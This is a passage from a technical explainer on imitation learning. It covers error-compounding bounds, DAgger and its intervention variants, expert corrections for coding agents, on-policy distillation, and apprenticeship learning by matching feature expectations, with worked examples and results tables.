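The quadratic bound and the guarantee for the log loss both depend on how often the learner chooses exactly the expert's action. Exact matching makes sense for words or buttons, but not for a steering wheel, where a learner that turns 23.416 degrees when the expert turns 23.417 counts as wrong despite driving almost perfectly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can get arbitrarily close to a simple continuous function and yet match it exactly with probability zero. The error rate ε is then 1, and both bounds become useless. Rounding the angle to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible again, but it leaves small errors that can grow exponentially.

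| Result | Actions | What stays fixed as the task gets longer | Growth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Exact matches possible | Error rate in the expert's situations | At most quadratic |
| Foster and colleagues | Exact matches possible, with the expert among the learner's possible policies and parameters shared | Number of demonstrations | Linear if each step earns reward, none if the total is capped |
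| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous | Average distance from the expert's actions | Exponential on the hardest tasks |

The exponential result concerns the hardest tasks, so it doesn't mean that every robot trained by cloning will fail. ACT, for instance, was trained by cloning and used continuous actions, and it did well in Cowling's tests once it had 100 demonstrations. It also executed its actions in chunks, which the theory now suggests may have helped.

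### Action chunks and deliberate noise

A policy that reacts to every new observation also reacts to its own errors, and a slightly wrong reaction can enlarge them. A policy that commits to a chunk of several actions at a time reacts less often, and if the machine is stable, earlier errors fade while the chunk runs. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially in stable machines.

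Chunking suits many robot arms because the policy only chooses a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and resists disturbances. However, long chunks slow the robot's reactions. In Cowling's tests, the arm could not respond if somebody moved the ball during a 3.3-second chunk. Chunking is also unsuitable for a machine that needs constant correction to stay upright.

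For less stable machines, Zhang and colleagues recommend using software during demonstrations to add small random errors to some of the expert's commands before the machine carries them out. The software records the action the expert intended in each resulting situation, so the data include many small recoveries. Pomerleau's shifted road images served the same purpose, but this method doesn't require generating images of the missing situations or calculating the right responses.

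The researchers proved that this noise is enough to avoid exponential growth when the expert's control reliably brings the machine back after a disturbance. The expert doesn't have to watch the learner. In a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that alternate between training and collecting more expert data. On a simulated humanoid, the alternating methods sometimes did worse than adding noise, in part because the early policies performed too badly to produce useful data.

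However, a jolt that is harmless to a simulated robot may be unacceptable in surgery or on a public road. Random noise also mostly teaches the learner to recover from small deviations, and some mistakes look nothing like noise, as when a coding agent has spent 20 turns searching the wrong file. For the learner to learn from those mistakes, the expert needs to see what it does.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, for this purpose. It works as follows:

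1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy. In early rounds, the expert may choose some of the actions to keep the run from going hopelessly wrong.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each situation the run reached.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that performs best in validation runs.

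In step 3 the expert doesn't have to control the car. If the learner steers right onto the verge, the expert might label that moment "hard left", even though the car keeps turning right. The next policy learns from that label what to do on the verge. The old data is kept because a policy trained only on the latest run could learn to get off the verge but forget how to take an ordinary bend.

How much this can help depends on *recoverability*, which Ross and colleagues measure with a number u. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a policy that disagrees with the expert at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself,

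J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

If the expert can always repair a wrong action with a loss of three steps, u is 3. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the loss is at most 0.3 steps, compared with 100 under the quadratic bound. But if one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, even the expert can't recover, so u is about as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Corrections can still teach the car how to behave near the cliff.

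DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound, to within a small constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. For DAgger, ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the data collected over those rounds. This may well be higher than the error rate on demonstrations alone, because the learner encounters more varied and often stranger situations than the expert does.

### A kart, Mario and handwriting

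Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space, which the kart can fall off. A person supplied the steering labels, and the learner calculated its steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a small image. Recording more expert laps did not reduce falls, because all the laps looked alike. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which chooses at random among the policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never after 15.

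The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The cloned policy often ran into an obstacle and stayed there. DAgger's learner also got stuck, but the planner labelled those situations and the next policies learned to jump free. These policies covered an average of about 2,980 units of a stage roughly 4,250 units long. When the planner also chose a share of Mario's actions, with that share halving each round, the average rose slightly to 3,030, probably because Mario spent less time stuck at the same obstacle, adding the same example to the training data.

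These results don't contradict Foster and colleagues, because neither game meets the conditions they set. A weighted sum of colours can hardly reproduce a person's steering, and a policy that receives only features of the screen can't copy a planner that has information about the future. The kart's steering was also continuous.

DAgger helped much less on a task where mistakes have little effect on what comes next. The task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using an image of each letter and the learner's own guess at the previous one. A policy that was always given the correct previous letter during training got 83.6% of letters right, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%.

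### Letting the expert take over

The kart experiment collected about 1,000 labels a lap for 20 laps. Many were probably redundant, and labelling is difficult. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Interventions* that an expert who has no control of the car can't feel the effect of a correction, so labels come late and tend to overcorrect. The learner also reaches situations that a competent driver would never need to handle, and some of these are dangerous in a real car.

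One response is for the learner to ask for help only when it seems necessary, such as when its confidence is low or several trained policies disagree. This reduces the number of labels needed, but people struggle to respond to sudden requests for single actions, and delays can make the vehicle unstable. In a variant called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert instead watches the learner drive, takes the wheel when something is going wrong, steers the car back on course and returns control. The stretches under expert control become new training data.

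HG-DAgger ignores the rest of the run, although it also contains information. Spencer and colleagues use it in a method called Expert Intervention Learning, which draws conclusions from every part of a run:

- While the expert leaves the learner alone, its actions are good enough.
- When the expert takes over, the learner had got into a bad situation.
- During the takeover, the expert's actions show a good way back.

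The method turns these conclusions into constraints on an estimate of how bad each action is in each situation. The learner then prefers actions that keep it in the good-enough region. Because the expert intervenes at the edges of a track, the learner may learn to stay near the middle even if the expert never demonstrated a lap.

In tests with a simulated and a real car, the learner acquired collision avoidance from scratch using a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth. It needed fewer expert actions than the methods the researchers compared it with. That minute doesn't include the time the expert spent watching, which may be most of the expert's work. The method also treats a lack of intervention as approval, so if the supervisor looks away for a moment, the learner learns that whatever it did then was acceptable.

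### Corrections for coding agents

A language model that works as an agent, reading files and running commands, can drift too, because everything it has written so far becomes part of the next situation. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift in models fixing software bugs. They used a numerical representation of the whole history at each turn to compare runs by students cloned from a stronger model with runs by the stronger model itself. The two sets grew slightly more alike until about turn 10, diverged sharply until turn 30, and then kept diverging more slowly.

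Standard DAgger fits such agents poorly. It would collect the expert's next action at each turn of the student's run but never carry it out, so nobody could test whether it would have led to a working fix. The researchers' alternative, released in December 2025, is to let the student start and the expert finish:

1. Draw a random turn number between 0 and 30.
2. Let the student work on the bug until that turn.
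3. Put the history into the expert's format and let the expert model continue, without telling it that another model did the earlier work.
4. Run the tests on the finished fix and discard the run if any test fails.
5. Discard runs with obvious repetition, then train the student on the expert's part only.

In one recorded run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The expert then took over from there, found the bug, wrote a fix and tested it. An ordinary demonstration would not show this kind of recovery, because the expert would not have wasted those 29 turns.

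On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, students trained with these corrections solved more problems than students trained on ordinary demonstrations. The relative gain was 14% at 7 billion parameters and 13% at 32 billion. At the larger size, the share solved rose from about 34.4% to 39.0%, or 23 additional problems. The student trained with corrections learned from an equal mixture of corrected runs and complete expert runs. Training on either kind alone worked less well, perhaps because a student also needs to see how a good run begins.

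Two details of the data preparation had large effects. The table shows the share of problems solved. The small student was tested on SWE-bench Lite, which is easier to run, and the large one on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Corrections, full method | 17% | 40.0% |
| Repetitive runs left in | 11% | 36.4% |
| Student's own turns included in training | 17% | 31.8% |

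The repetition filter removes a run if the agent takes an identical action three times in a row or uses file-reading commands at least 20 times in a row. It removed only 8.5% of the runs in the small setting and 3.6% in the large one. All of the removed runs had passed their tests, since an agent can repeat itself and still fix an easy bug. With the repetitive runs left in, the small student ended up worse than before training, so passing the tests was evidently not enough to make a run worth copying.

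The researchers also report that later handovers help more, but the evidence is weak. Students trained on handovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of problems, respectively, a difference of only eight problems out of 500 between the lowest and highest results.

### Correcting only the first error

An expert that finishes the whole task may use skills that the student doesn't have. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the teacher intervene as little as possible. The student attempts a problem, and if the answer is wrong, the teacher replaces the earliest faulty step and the student continues from there. The teacher can correct further errors in the same way, up to five attempts. A corrected run becomes training data only if the student reaches the right answer.

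The student produces most of such a run, which seems to conflict with the finding that training on the student's turns removed nearly all of the larger coding agent's gain. The results probably differ because the coding runs kept the student's failed searches, while Lyu and colleagues replace the steps that the teacher identifies as wrong.

After this training and a round of RL, a 7-billion-parameter student performed about as well as its 72-billion-parameter teacher across 12 benchmarks. The RL started from the correct steps just before an earlier error, so each practice attempt was short. Because the student also went through RL, the result doesn't show how much the corrections alone contributed.

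Lyu and colleagues also argue that their corrections reduce the growth of errors from quadratic to linear in the horizon. They assume that the trained student has a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and they count every wrong step equally, even one that ruins the rest of the task. The linear bound follows almost immediately from these assumptions, but experiments are needed to show whether the training produces the low error rate.

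### On-policy distillation

When the expert is a language model, it can score every token the student writes, at a small fraction of the cost of a human expert. This is *on-policy distillation*. Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and "on-policy" means that the student writes the text. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, traces the idea to DAgger, since both collect the expert's feedback in situations that the learner reaches.

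A common version gives each token a score:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

In the earlier example, a student completing "The capital is" for Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.3. If the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.98, writing "Sydney" scores log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9, and training makes that word less likely. Writing "Canberra" scores about +1.2, and training makes it more likely. Scores average zero when the two models agree completely. Each token gets its own score, whereas RL on final answers would give one score for the whole answer.

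According to Zhang, public technical reports on Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe this kind of training. Developers use it to transfer ability from a large model to a small one, to combine several specialised models, and to keep a model from losing skills in later stages of training.

### When the teacher's advice stops being useful

Like DAgger, the method assumes that the teacher gives good advice wherever the student ends up. But a language model continuing a student's bad reasoning is a less dependable teacher than a driver showing how to steer a car back onto the road.

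In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption fails when small models use tools. When a student only writes text, it usually drifts away from its teacher gradually. But one faulty tool call can insert a wrong result into the history, and the student then reasons from it and makes more faulty calls. The teacher rarely makes such calls, so the history soon looks unlike anything it would write. In 800 sampled runs, the teacher's predictions became more uncertain and erratic in the later steps of failed attempts. Training the student on these predictions can become unstable or even collapse.

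One remedy is to give the teacher less weight as the student's predictions diverge from the teacher's. For each step between tool calls, the program measures the average gap between the two models' log probabilities. A step's weight is roughly the gap at the first step divided by the gap at the current one, so if the gap has tripled, the teacher's signal counts for a third as much. The weight rises again if the gap narrows.

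The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. The 4-billion-parameter teacher scored 61.6%.

| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Cloning of example solutions | 9.0% | 25.9% |
| RL on final answers | 11.3% | 25.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 20.0% | 36.3% |
| SOD | 24.2% | 43.0% |

Even without the remedy, on-policy distillation did far better than cloning or RL, so the failure limits the method but doesn't make it useless. However, the training sets were unequal, with about 3,000 example solutions but about 30,000 problems for RL. Zhong and colleagues also combine their weighting with a reward for correct final answers, which may explain some of SOD's lead.

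Zhang's survey collects other failures that researchers reported in 2026. In one, training lowers the probability of "Sydney" after a negative score, but the score doesn't indicate which word should replace it. The lost probability goes to other words according to the probabilities the student already gave them. That works if "Canberra" was the student's next choice. But if the student gave "Canberra" almost no probability and "Melbourne" a high one, most of the lost probability goes to another wrong answer. Comparing the two models' probabilities for many possible words at each position avoids this, but takes more computation.

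It is also hard to decide how far ahead to look when scoring a token. An early token can lead the student into a bad line of reasoning hundreds of tokens later, and scoring each token separately ignores this. Adding all the later scores to the early token's score includes the effect but makes training much noisier. Zhang cites an analysis by Fu and colleagues in which the worst-case noise grows with the fourth power of the answer's length, compared with the square for separate scores. Doubling the length then multiplies the worst-case noise by 16 instead of four. The later scores also come from the least reliable advice.

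Closer agreement with the teacher on individual tokens doesn't always lead to more completed tasks. A student can match its teacher on thousands of ordinary words and still make one wrong decision that makes the task fail. Some developers, including MiMo's, therefore combine the teacher's scores with a check on the outcome.

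## Inferring a reward by matching the expert's totals

Each correction teaches the learner how to respond in one kind of situation, so corrections take a lot of an expert's time. An inferred reward can also guide the learner in situations the expert never showed, as in the example of the robot crossing a city. Abbeel and Ng chose to infer a reward for this reason. They noted that the field of RL treats the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

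### Many rewards explain the same driving

Suppose a driver on an American highway stays in the right lane throughout a recording. The driver may like the right lane, prefer the slowest lane, or want to be near the exits. A reward for any one of these makes the recorded behaviour optimal, so we can't tell from the recording which is correct. The difference would matter in Britain, where slow traffic and exits are on the left and a reward for being in the right lane would keep the car in the overtaking lane.

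Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding the same amount to every step of a task that never ends. A reward of zero everywhere is a more serious problem, because it gives a learner no reason to prefer the expert's policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* considers the rewards that make the observed policy optimal and chooses one that separates that policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. A standard linear program can find such a reward. This rule excludes the zero reward, but the chosen reward may still not be the expert's.

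### Why matching totals is enough

Abbeel and Ng's way round the ambiguity depends on their assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With k features, they write the reward for a state as w·φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's *feature expectations* are the average discounted totals of these features over a run:

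μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

A policy's totals, μ(π), are a list of k numbers, one for each feature. The weights w are the same at every step, so they can be applied after adding up the features instead of before. The value of a policy is therefore w·μ(π), and two policies with the same totals have the same value whatever the weights are.

Policies with similar totals also have similar values. If μE stands for the expert's totals and the learner's lie within a distance ε of them, then

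|V(π) − V(πE)| = |w·(μ(π) − μE)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μE‖ ≤ ε

The double bars mean ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because the limit on the weights keeps their length at or below 1. For example, if the learner's totals differ from the expert's only by 0.03 on one feature and 0.04 on another, the distance between them is 0.05. The learner's value is then within 0.05 of the expert's under every allowed set of weights, including the true one.

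The learner can estimate the expert's totals by averaging them over the demonstrations, so it never has to choose between the rewards that fit. However, the guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert drove. It extends to new traffic of the same kind, because a policy responds to whatever state it is in, but not to a new road, where the expert's old totals may be impossible or undesirable. Rewards were attractive because they could transfer to new environments, and the method avoids the ambiguity partly by giving up a guarantee of that transfer.

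### The algorithm in two versions

The procedure alternates between guessing a reward and training on it:

1. Estimate the expert's totals from the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and compute its totals.
2. Find weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by as wide a margin t as possible.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Use RL to find the best policy for the reward with those weights.
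5. Compute the new policy's totals, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In the *max-margin* version, step 2 solves an optimisation problem:

maximise t, subject to w·μE ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every earlier policy πⱼ, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, solves the same problem when it separates two groups of points. Here one group contains only the expert's totals, and the other contains the totals of the earlier policies. The margin equals the distance from the expert's totals to those of the nearest *mixture* of the earlier policies. A mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each run, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end, so its totals are the average of the policies' totals, weighted by those probabilities.

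The *projection* version does without the optimisation. It keeps the totals of one running mixture, μ̄, and uses the remaining gap as the weights, so w = μE − μ̄ and t is the length of w. Once RL has found a new policy with totals μ′, the program moves μ̄ along the straight line towards μ′ and stops at the point closest to the expert:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ′ − μ̄), where α = (μ′ − μ̄)·(μE − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖²

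The number α is also the new policy's share of the mixture, and each earlier policy's share is multiplied by 1 − α.

### Three lanes worked by hand

An example with invented numbers illustrates the projection version. The two features are "in the right lane" and "in the middle lane", rescaled so that each total is the share of time spent in that lane. The car has only three policies: keep left, with totals (0, 0), keep right, (1, 0), and keep to the middle, (0, 1). The expert's totals are (0.6, 0.3), so the expert spent the remaining tenth of the time in the left lane.

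| Round | Weights | Best policy for them | Share α | Totals of the mixture | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Keep left (chosen freely) | – | (0, 0) | 0.671 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.3) | Keep right | 0.600 | (0.6, 0) | 0.300 |
| 2 | (0, 0.3) | Keep to the middle | 0.221 | (0.468, 0.221) | 0.154 |
| 3 | (0.132, 0.079) | Keep right | 0.159 | (0.553, 0.185) | 0.124 |

In round 2, for instance, the mixture already spends enough time in the right lane but none in the middle, so the weights are (0, 0.3) and the best policy is to keep to the middle. The line from (0.6, 0) to (0, 1) runs in the direction (−0.6, 1), so α = 0.3 / (0.36 + 1), or about 0.221.

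After three rounds, the mixture keeps left on 26% of drives, right on 55% and to the middle on 19%, while the exact answer is 10%, 60% and 30%. The max-margin version finds the exact answer as soon as all three policies are on the list, because it can change every share at once. The projection version adds weight only to the newest policy, so the arbitrary starting policy loses its share slowly.

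The weights in the table measure where the mixture still falls short of the driver's totals, not what the driver prefers. Those in round 3 favour the right lane, but the next ones would be (0.047, 0.115), which favour the middle by more than two to one. If the match were exact, the weights would all be zero, which is the uninformative reward that Ng and Russell wanted to exclude.

Only zero weights make this driver optimal, because under any others at least one of the three simple policies scores higher. If the right lane is worth 1 and the middle lane 0.5, for example, the driver earns 0.75 and keeping right earns 1. Gammelli and colleagues warn that the max-margin step may return a margin and weights of zero when the expert is imperfect in this way. They recommend a later method, maximum margin planning, which lets some alternatives beat the expert at a penalty and so still finds an informative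 reward. Zero weights are a problem for somebody who wants the reward itself, but they don't affect the policy, because its guarantee depends only on the totals.

A policy that matches the expert's totals perfectly can also behave very differently from the expert. The exact mixture stays in one lane for each whole drive, while the driver may have changed lanes every minute. This difference doesn't affect value under these two features. If lane changes matter, the reward needs a feature for them.

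*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to turn any mixture into a single policy with the same totals. In each state, this policy chooses each action as often as the mixture would take it there on average. The paper also shows that the projection version is essentially the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for finding the best point in a region without listing its corners. Here the corners come from fixed policies, and a world with 16,384 states and four actions has 4 to the power of 16,384 of them. Each round of RL finds only the next useful corner.

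This connection suggests a remedy for the slow progress in the table. An "away step" takes weight directly from a policy that no longer belongs in the mixture. In round 3 of the example, taking weight from the keep-left policy cuts the distance from 0.154 to 0.015, while the ordinary step cuts it only to 0.124. Zahavy and colleagues proved that with away steps the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), and away steps also did better in their experiments.

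### How much data and computation the theory asks for

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems that apply to both versions. The first limits the number of rounds. If the expert's totals are known exactly, the algorithm comes within ε of them after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)) )

rounds, where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". The proof works by showing that each round shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed proportion until it reaches ε. With 15 features and an error of 10% of the largest possible value, the constants in the proof give about 11,000 rounds.

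The second theorem concerns the number of demonstrations, m. The learned policy's value is within ε of the expert's or better, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), so an error of 10% of the maximum means ε(1 − γ) is 0.1. For 15 features and 95% confidence, m is 2 × 15 / 0.01 × log(600), or about 19,200 demonstrations. At two minutes each, they would take 640 hours of driving. The driving experiment used one two-minute demonstration for each style.

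Most of the gap arises because the theorem is conservative. It gives a number that is sufficient even for features that vary as much as possible from one drive to the next. It also requires all 15 estimates to be simultaneously accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points. Finally, it counts each demonstration as one observation, even though the driver passes many cars in a two-minute drive, which provides many partly separate examples of how the driver deals with traffic.

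But the experiment also had an easier standard to meet, because nobody had specified a true reward and the researchers could not check whether the result was within 10% of the expert's value. One short drive is especially poor evidence about rare events. A driver who hits another car once every ten minutes on average has about an 82% chance of completing a two-minute demonstration without a collision, and would then look safe.

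### The gridworld test

Abbeel and Ng used a simulated world with a known reward so that they could measure performance properly. The world was a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which the learner could move in four directions. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the learner in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each one a 10% chance of containing a reward. Each region had one feature, which showed whether the learner was in it. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy.

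The algorithm needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance. The researchers compared it with three simple ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The experiment tested up to 100,000 demonstrations, and this method needed far more of them than the algorithm did. The other two methods used the same rule throughout each region, based on how often the expert had chosen each direction there. They did better than the first method when demonstrations were scarce, but could never reach the expert's level, because the best direction varies within a region. When the researchers told the algorithm which regions contained rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

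These results are good evidence that inferring a reward can save an expert's time, but the conditions favoured the algorithm. It had an exact model of how moves worked in the grid and could compute the best policy for any reward, while the copying methods used neither. Its features also matched the true reward perfectly. The reported score was for the best policy on the algorithm's list, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward.

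The projection and max-margin versions of the algorithm converged at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster. The lane example, where the max-margin version performs much better, is therefore a poor guide to how the two compare on larger problems.

### Five driving styles

For the driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng used 15 features. Five recorded the car's position across the road, including the verge on either side, and ten recorded the distance to the closest car in the same lane. They demonstrated five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous:

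- **Nice** avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right, with the verge as a last resort.
- **Nasty** hits as many cars as possible.
- **Right lane nice** keeps right, but uses the verge to avoid a collision.
- **Right lane nasty** drives on the right verge and comes back onto the road to hit cars.
- **Middle lane** stays in the middle and ignores all other traffic.

The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style. The table compares the demonstration with the learned policy on two features, each measured as a share of time. It also gives the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the policy.

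| Style | Colliding, driver | Colliding, learner | Right lane, driver | Right lane, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | 59.8% | 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0% | 0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.009 |

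The learner reproduced the character of every style, and the weights on collisions have sensible signs. It matched the nasty style least closely, spending 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the driver's 47%. On the six features reported in the paper, the learner's totals are about 0.19 from the driver's for that style and 0.05 or less for the others. In one of the two right-lane styles, the driver spent 70.58% of the time in the right lane and 29.08% on the verge, and in the other these figures are exactly swapped. That would be a strange coincidence for two separate drives, so one of the rows may contain a copying error.

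Other weights give further reason not to read them as the driver's reward. The middle-lane driver used neither outer lane and had no reason to prefer one to the other, yet the weight is −0.51 on the right lane and −0.28 on the left. For the nasty style, the weight on the left verge is about 20 times as negative as that on the right, although the driver never touched either verge.

A person also chose the final policy. Each run produced a list of policies, and the researchers selected one by looking at how it drove. This is consistent with their theory, which guarantees that for any allowed weights at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the expert. But the theory doesn't identify that policy, because the choice depends on the unknown weights. They show that with k features the list can always be cut to k + 1 policies, or 16 here, which is few enough to inspect. The published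 results therefore depend on a human judgement of the driving as well as on inference from a demonstration. A mixture of the policies with the best-fitting shares would have removed the need for that judgement, but it would have switched unpredictably between policies from one drive to the next.

### Doing better than a bad expert

Matching the expert's totals keeps the learner's value from falling below the expert's, but also from rising above it. If the expert crashes often, a learner that matches it perfectly will too. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the upper limit by also telling the learner whether more of each feature is good or bad.

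They define every feature so that more is better, and treat learning as a game between two players. One player chooses a mixture of policies, ψ, and the other chooses the weights that make this mixture look as bad as possible compared with the expert:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μE]

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For any such weights, some policy does at least as well as the expert. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same whichever player chooses first, so it is never below zero. The learner's value is at least the expert's value plus v*, minus a small error.

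In the lane example, suppose that time in the right and middle lanes is known to be good and time in the left lane is worth nothing. A mixture that keeps to the right lane on 65% of drives and the middle lane on 35% has totals of (0.65, 0.35). Both are 0.05 above the expert's, so the mixture is better by 0.05 whatever the weights. The improvement comes from the tenth of the time the expert spent in the left lane.

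To find such a mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then lowers each feature's weight by a factor that depends on how well the new policy did on that feature compared with the expert. Features on which the policy lags therefore count for more in the next round. At the end, every policy gets an equal share of the mixture.

The required number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's theorem. Going from 15 features to 30 multiplies log k by about 1.3 and k log k by about 2.5. Syed and Schapire's analysis also requires fewer demonstrations when there are many features, but they believe this part of it also applies to the projection version.

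They tested both algorithms in a similar driving simulator, with features for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and speed.

| Demonstrator | Result | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection version | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Game version | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
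| | Projection version | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Game version | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game version | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection version copied both bad drivers faithfully, while the game version improved on both. The last row shows that the game version learned to drive at medium speed with no accidents even without demonstrations, just as it did from the terrible driver's demonstrations. The directions of the features therefore supplied all the useful information in that case.

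Learning from the fast driver made the result less safe than having no expert. Speed might have been the only thing that mattered, so the learner had to go at least as fast as the driver to be sure of doing as well, and it still hit another car every two seconds. An expert who is good in some respects and bad in others can therefore hold this method back too.

If a programmer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

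### What the method needs to know in advance

Both algorithms depend on a programmer to choose the right features. That is usually easier than choosing weights, but the guarantee covers only the chosen features. The 15 driving features describe the lane and the nearest car in it, but not lane changes. A policy that weaved constantly between lanes could therefore match a calm driver's totals, and nothing in the RL step would penalize the weaving.

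If the feature list is incomplete, the result degrades gradually. Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest gap, in any state, between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the features. Omitting a feature that rarely matters therefore does little harm, but the harm may be very large if the feature separates safe from fatal driving.

At the other extreme, a programmer could avoid choosing features by giving every state its own. Any reward that depends on the state is then a weighted sum of the features. However, the number of demonstrations in the second theorem grows slightly faster than the number of features. For the gridworld at 10% error and 95% confidence, it is about 100,000 with one feature for each region and 44 million with one for each cell. Neither number is realistic, since the experiment needed far fewer than 100,000, but the comparison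 shows how much well-chosen features can reduce the number. A separate feature for every cell also gives the algorithm no information about the similarity of neighbouring cells.

The amount of computation RL needs is a more practical obstacle, because every round requires a near-optimal policy for a new reward. The gridworld was small enough to solve exactly, and the driving experiment used a simplified version of the simulator with a limited number of states. In the simulations of human bodies mentioned earlier, training on one reward takes 12 to 72 hours, so 30 rounds would take 15 to 90 days. Starting each round from the previous policy might shorten this considerably. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* points out that running RL at every iteration can require an extreme amount of computation in large domains. Its alternative trains the policy directly, without choosing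 a single reward.

RL also needs a model of the environment or somewhere to practise. Syed and Schapire sketch how a learner could estimate the dynamics from the demonstrations alone. The learner uses the estimate only for actions the expert took often and treats any other action as leading to a dead end. This keeps it close to what the expert did. But the number of demonstrations in their guarantee grows with the cube of the number of states, so the guarantee is useless in practice for a grid of 16,384 cells.

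When only a simulator is available, the learner has to estimate its own totals from practice runs too. Zahavy and colleagues designed a version of their algorithm that works with these estimates. The expert's estimated totals can also, by chance, be ones that no policy can produce. Any algorithm can then at best find the mixture of policies whose totals are closest to them.

### Matching as fooling a classifier

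Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes the 2004 method as a form of mimicry in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. In his reading, step 2 trains a classifier to tell the expert from the learner, step 4 trains the learner to be classified as the expert, and the "reward" is the classifier's score. The classifier has to separate the expert from all the earlier policies, because training it against only the latest one could make the learner cycle through the same policies. The correspondence is close, because the max-margin step trains a support vector machine. It also explains why the weights change so much from round to round, since they pick out whatever currently distinguishes the learner from the expert.

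Christiano uses this reading to identify a way the method can fail. Suppose a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may then learn that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained on that reward may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Abbeel and Ng's theorems exclude this failure by assuming that RL finds a near-optimal policy for every reward. In practice, RL often doesn't, particularly when a feature depends on a skill the learner lacks.

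His remedy is for the human player to look at what the classifier has learned, stop collecting stars, and try to score well in ways the classifier can't recognise as human. This makes sense if the stars were incidental, but if they were necessary for winning, the human would be demonstrating a worse way to play.

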